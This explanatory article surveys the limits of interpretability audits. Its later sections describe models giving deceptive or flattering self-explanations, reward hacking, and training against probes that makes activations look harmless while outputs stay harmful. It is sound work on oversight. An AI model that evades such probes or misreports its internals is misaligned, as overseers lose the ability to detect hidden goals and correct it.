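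Searching again may not help much, because some behaviours are harder to find than others. If two searches failed independently, each with a 42% chance of missing the behaviour, the remaining chance that it is present would fall to 1.9%. But in the extreme case where a search always finds the same 58% of behaviours and never finds the rest, repeating it would leave the chance at 4.5%, and the auditors would need a different kind of search.

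Incomplete coverage has the same effect. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that reports finding no deception circuit after examining only 30% of a model's computations. If such a circuit is equally likely to be anywhere, and the team would always recognise it, a 10% prior probability that one exists falls only to 7.2%. In another example, a team examines the 1,000 features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour and finds none that contribute to deception, but it has missed the contributing features that have innocent labels.

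The recommended safeguard is to state exactly what the analysis covered. A team could report that it found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, which estimate how much each component influences the output. This is much better than "there is no deception circuit", but readers still can't judge from it how likely a circuit is to be somewhere else. Researchers have no agreed way to measure what share of a model's computation an analysis covers, and a backup pathway can take over after they remove the circuit they found.

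Even careful analyses can turn out to be incomplete. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations of a shape. A year later, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and offered a broader account that includes them. These were tiny networks trained on a single task, so a claim to have fully explained part of a large language model deserves more doubt.

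### Explanations that a synonym can change

An audit's results can depend too much on the exact wording of a prompt, even when the audit examines the right features. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studied interpretable replacement networks, which are sparse networks that stand in for part of a model so that people can read its features. One kind is the sparse autoencoder. Another is the transcoder, which predicts the output of one of the model's blocks from that block's input.

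In their main example, a user asks how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment available online. At one layer of Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B, four of the eight strongest features have labels about biology, such as cellular processes and mould growth. A safety system that uses these features might block the request. The researchers then considered trivial wording changes, such as "somebody" for "someone". They drew a box around the resulting activations and searched inside it for the point that best suppressed the biological features. At that point, all four had dropped out of the top eight, replaced by features with labels about topics like research methods and professional responsibility.

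Ladner and Althoff measure such changes by dividing the number of features that two lists share by the total number of distinct features in the two lists. Two lists of 20 that share 12 features contain 28 distinct features, so their overlap is 12/28, or 0.43. Across nine sets of replacement networks for five small open models, replacing one word with a synonym could reduce the average overlap to between 0.37 and 0.79, and rephrasing the sentence could reduce it to between 0.13 and 0.54.

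These are worst cases, and a point inside the box may not be the activation of any real sentence, so ordinary rewording may change the features less. The features may also change because the model's computation has changed. GPT-2 predicted a different next token after 21% of the one-word changes, and a faithful explanation should reflect that.

An attack can find a bad case but can't rule out worse ones, so Ladner and Althoff also try to prove limits that hold everywhere in the box. An interpretation needs two such guarantees. The first is that each entry of the replacement network's output stays within some small amount δ of the model's, and the second is that the important features remain among the strongest.

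For the guarantee about features, software calculates the lowest and highest value that each feature can take inside the box. A feature is certain to stay in the top *K* if fewer than *K* others can reach its lowest value. Suppose *K* is 2 and three features have these ranges:

| Feature | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 4 |

Only B can reach A's lowest value of 5, so A is certain to stay in the top two. Both A and C can reach B's lowest value of 3, so B might drop out. B therefore gets no certificate, although it may never drop out.

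Neither guarantee is enough alone. A replacement network that always showed the same harmless features would have perfect overlap but reveal nothing about the model. A network that follows the model closely can still show different features after every small change in wording, if the model itself is that sensitive.

The results so far are modest. In GPT-2, the replacement networks became less faithful in later layers. When the researchers retrained the layer 6 autoencoder for worst-case performance, the error bound they could guarantee improved by about 90%, but they could still guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features.

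Each certificate also covers only one layer. To certify a whole model, researchers would have to show that everything one block can produce falls inside the box certified for the next. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the certified box is still about five times too small. Even a certificate for the whole model wouldn't show that the labels are right or that every dangerous concept has a feature.

### One mistake repeated across millions of labels

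When several people label features, they make somewhat different mistakes, and one may notice another's. A single language model that labels every feature can make the same mistake each time. If it tends to overlook informal French, for example, it will mislabel every feature that responds to informal French, and each label may look reasonable on its own.

Barez and colleagues propose that human experts review a random sample of the explanations, for example 5%. This works well against common mistakes. If 1% of a million explanations share an error, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten with that error, which should be enough for someone to see the pattern. Because the absolute size of the sample is what matters here, reviewers need far fewer than the 50,000 explanations that 5% would give them.

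But 5% is far too little for a rare mistake that matters a lot. If exactly one label is critically wrong, the chance that it is in the sample is 0.05, even though the experts have to read 50,000 labels. If there are 14 such errors, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%.

Catching one could lead reviewers to the other 13 if all 14 have a common cause. Otherwise, reviewers will probably miss most of the rest.

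Reviewers could instead concentrate on features whose labels sound relevant to safety, as Barez and colleagues also suggest. But they would then be using the labels to decide which labels to check. If the assistant has labelled a feature for deception as "theatre reviews", reviewers won't pick it. It would be better to choose at least some features by their measured effect on the model's behaviour. The swap test for attention heads is similar, because it doesn't depend on what a language model wrote about them.

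A second explainer from another developer can also help, but it may have learned the same misconceptions from similar training text. Barez and colleagues also warn that if developers use automated explanations to improve the models that write the next explanations, errors can compound while the scores keep rising.

### Trusting work because it looks thorough

The sampling calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. This is unlikely because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output even when there are signs that it is wrong. An interpretability pipeline can produce a neat label, a score and a chart for every feature, which can make its output look more rigorous than it is. Barez and colleagues point out that the language models involved may report only their positive results, or adjust an explanation to fit what the user seems to want to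 hear.

A large catalogue of high-scoring labels is not evidence that researchers have found what a model learned. Heap and colleagues, whom Ladner and Althoff cite, trained sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The labels for the resulting features scored about as well as labels for trained networks.

Barez and colleagues would not tell reviewers which explanations came from the random sample, which an automatic check had flagged, and which had already passed other tests. This stops reviewers from being less careful with explanations that have already passed. The explanation itself can still influence them, because a reviewer who reads "days of the week" before looking at the examples will tend to see days of the week. Reviewers could write their own label before reading the explanation, although this takes longer.

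Auditors could also measure the bias by adding deliberately false labels to the sample. If reviewers catch only 60% of these, the chance of catching a single critical error in a 5% sample falls from 5% to 3%, and the chance of catching at least one of 14 such errors falls from 51% to 35%.

### When the report itself misleads

The problems so far have been honest mistakes by the assistant and too much trust from the reader. A target or an assistant could also give a deceptive account of what is happening inside the target. In a 2025 experiment by Lermen and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues cite, language models produced deceptive explanations.

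A report can also mislead without any plan to deceive. Training that rewards a model for pleasing users may teach it to give the explanation they will like best. It can also teach the model to avoid explanations that would set off a safety filter. For someone deciding whether to release the model, this may be as bad as a deliberate lie.

Barez and colleagues describe four procedures for checking what a model reports about itself:

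1. **Causal interventions.** If a model claims that a feature led to its answer, removing the feature should change the answer.
2. **Comparison with other methods.** Probes, sparse autoencoders or circuit analysis should find the information that the model says it used.
3. **Rewording and resampling.** The explanation should stay the same when someone rewords the question or asks it again.
4. **Calibration.** Explanations that the model is more confident about should be right more often.

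Researchers have tried versions of all four, but mostly on activation decoders. Barez and colleagues treat decoders separately from self-reports because a decoder is technically another model, even when it started as a copy of the target.

Causal interventions have been tested most directly on self-reports. After training, Qwen3-8B correctly predicted 64% of the results when researchers replaced some of its activations. The clearest case for decoders is the rhyming couplet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rhyme about half the time by adding a difference to Claude Opus 4.6's activation, but the rhyme didn't change when they replaced the activation with one rebuilt from the edited explanation. On Claude Haiku 3.5, they used an autoencoder for the layer where earlier research had located the planning, and the same replacement consistently produced "mouse". A failed intervention therefore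 doesn't necessarily refute an explanation, because the researchers may have intervened at the wrong layer or the reconstruction may have been too poor.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked explanations against sparse autoencoder features and found that they generally agreed, but the features tend to be broader. For example, a feature for Korean history would be consistent with a claim about a particular Korean king, whether or not the text mentions him.

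The other two procedures have exposed the problems already seen with activation oracles. The oracles' accuracy changed when researchers reworded the question, and their written confidence did not predict whether they were right.

All four procedures test what a report includes, but they can't show that it leaves nothing out. A model with a consistent false story could also pass the rewording check easily. Barez and colleagues conclude that a model's own report can't rule out deceptive reasoning or a hidden objective. They recommend using such reports to suggest ideas and decide what to investigate first.

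If the assistant itself misleads, people can ask other assistants to check its explanations. Barez and colleagues include this check in their outline of an automated pipeline. It helps only to the extent that the other assistants don't share the first one's faults, and someone still has to decide which to believe when they disagree. A causal test on the target can sometimes resolve the disagreement without relying on any of them.

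### Training a model until its explanations look harmless

Once a tool reveals a problematic behaviour, developers may want to train the model until the tool no longer reveals it. This is risky because a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise for it (Goodhart's law). Training might remove the behaviour, or it might change the activations so that the tool can no longer detect it.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a direct test with probes. One of the models was a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that no longer refused harmful requests. At each step the model wrote answers, a probe gave each token a score *z*, with positive scores meaning harmful, and training reduced

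max(0, 1 + z).

A token with a score of 2 has a loss of 3, and the loss reaches zero once the score falls to −1. A second term kept the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones. The model could lower its loss by writing something harmless or by writing the same thing with different activations.

When the researchers kept the probe fixed, the activations soon moved to the side it classified as harmless, but the model's answers stayed harmful. Someone monitoring the model with that probe would have concluded that the training had worked.

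When the researchers updated the probe after every step, harmful answers became much less common, and a newly trained probe could still detect harmful content about as well as before. But the model rarely learned to refuse. When a user asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, it reinterpreted the request and gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. The answer is harmless, but it is hard to say what the model has learned about such requests.

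Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, describe three ways a probe can stop detecting a concept during training. The concept can move to a different direction, disappear from the layer, or survive in a form that no linear probe can read. As an example of the third, suppose two entries of an activation are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when a concept is present, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it is absent. No straight line separates the two cases. But the product of the entries is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, so a monitor that multiplies them can still detect the concept.

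The researchers call this "circumvention" to avoid implying that the model intends to hide anything. Training makes whatever changes reduce the loss, and sometimes those changes affect the part of the model that the probe reads.

The results are fairly encouraging. In most settings, a linear probe refitted after training could find the concept again. The original probe's reliability depended on how training used its score. When the score served only as a reward, making low-scoring answers more likely, the original probe stayed largely reliable. When training could also adjust the activations directly to lower the score, the probe could become much less accurate. This happened in one experiment with reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is graded, even though training had suppressed the hacking.

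Fel and colleagues got better results on harmfulness when they took readings from a frozen copy of the original model than when they continuously updated the probes. In the experiment where a fixed probe failed, the probe read the model that was changing. Here, the frozen copy reads the text that the trained model writes, so the trained model can affect the reading only by writing something different. The method therefore suits behaviour that shows in the text, but it would be much less useful for reasoning that the model never writes down, which is often what people want an explanation of its internals to reveal.

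Even if a concept can still be detected in a model, people may not know what its presence means. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained models to prefer responses that a toxicity probe scored well. Toxicity stayed easier to detect in these models than in models trained similarly with a classifier. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the training had removed toxic reasoning or had left it in place while the model wrote polite text.

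Training can also make activations easier to read. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), "observer training", a form of introspective training, raised the monitoring score of activation oracles for Qwen3.6-27B from 0.638 to 0.829. Training for honesty made the model easier to monitor from its transcripts but left the oracles' score almost unchanged at 0.639. So the danger comes from rewarding particular readings, and some kinds of training avoid it.

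*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an essay on a personal blog, argues that rewarding a model for harmless-sounding explanations from a natural language autoencoder would spoil the method. The target model stays frozen while the autoencoder trains, so nothing pushes it towards activations that produce such explanations. Rewarding it for them would create that pressure. The probe experiments didn't use this kind of reward, so the argument is by analogy, but their results make it plausible. The essay suggests that companies buying access to a model ask the developer whether decoded explanations have ever influenced its training.

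Refitting the tool is a less certain safeguard when detecting hidden goals than when detecting harmful text. The researchers could refit their harmfulness probe because they had 750 harmful and 750 harmless examples, but nobody has labelled examples of a goal they haven't discovered. A natural language autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples, but training a new one after every change to a large model would be expensive.

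Developers can also cause this problem without using the tool in training. Suppose they audit a model, find a hidden behaviour, retrain the model and audit it again, and that the retraining never removes the behaviour. If each audit independently misses it 42% of the time, the chance that the model passes at least one of five audits is

1 − 0.58⁵ ≈ 93%.

If developers audit successive versions of a model and release the first one that passes, they are selecting for versions whose problems the audit misses. It would reduce this problem to keep one tool out of both training and the repeated audits, and use it once at the end. That tool would still need to measure something different from what the others measure, because training that makes one tool fail may make similar tools fail too.

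### The five layers of safeguards

Barez and colleagues propose a five-layer framework for automated interpretability that combines several of these checks. Researchers have so far tried parts of it in separate studies.

| Layer | What it requires | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Human sampling | Experts review a random share of explanations without knowing which ones have passed other checks | Two researchers marked 186 explanations by hand and agreed with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' automatic grader on 97% |
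| Consistency and causal checks | The pipeline explains the same thing several times, ideally with different models, and tests some explanations by intervening | Repeated sampling helped identify oracles' better answers, and about half of the interventions on the rhyme worked |
| Adversarial tests | Auditors build features designed to fool the pipeline and see whether they do | Ladner and Althoff attacked replacement networks through small changes in wording, without building deceptive features |
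| Error rates | The pipeline gives calibrated confidence, faces problems with known answers and reports its estimated error rate with every result | Planted behaviours and artificial neurons provide known answers, but oracles' written confidence was unreliable |
| Rules for regulators | Regulators separate untested hypotheses from validated findings, require records of versions and repeat the evaluation after updates | These are rules for institutions, which are harder to test by experiment |

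The tests are narrower than the requirements. For example, the 97% agreement is about whether an explanation mentions a test, and the two researchers and the grader could agree on that even if the explanation was wrong about what Claude was thinking. The known answers come mostly from behaviours and neurons that researchers built, so an error rate measured on them may not hold for a model's natural features.

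The layers can also all miss a dangerous concept if the sparse autoencoder never found a feature for it. Human sampling and consistency checks both start from explanations the pipeline has already produced, so they would have nothing to sample or repeat. A test with known answers would reveal the gap only if the auditors had planted something similar. For this reason, Barez and colleagues recommend combining interpretability with behavioural tests, so that one can catch what the other misses.

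Repeating the evaluation after updates is probably the easiest rule to neglect, because tools usually stop working without warning. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* shows why checking overall rates is not enough. After introspective training, the model lied about as often as before, or slightly less. But in one test, the original model hadn't lied on 14 of the 29 questions on which the trained model lied. An auditor who rechecked only the questions the original model had lied on would have missed almost half of the lies.
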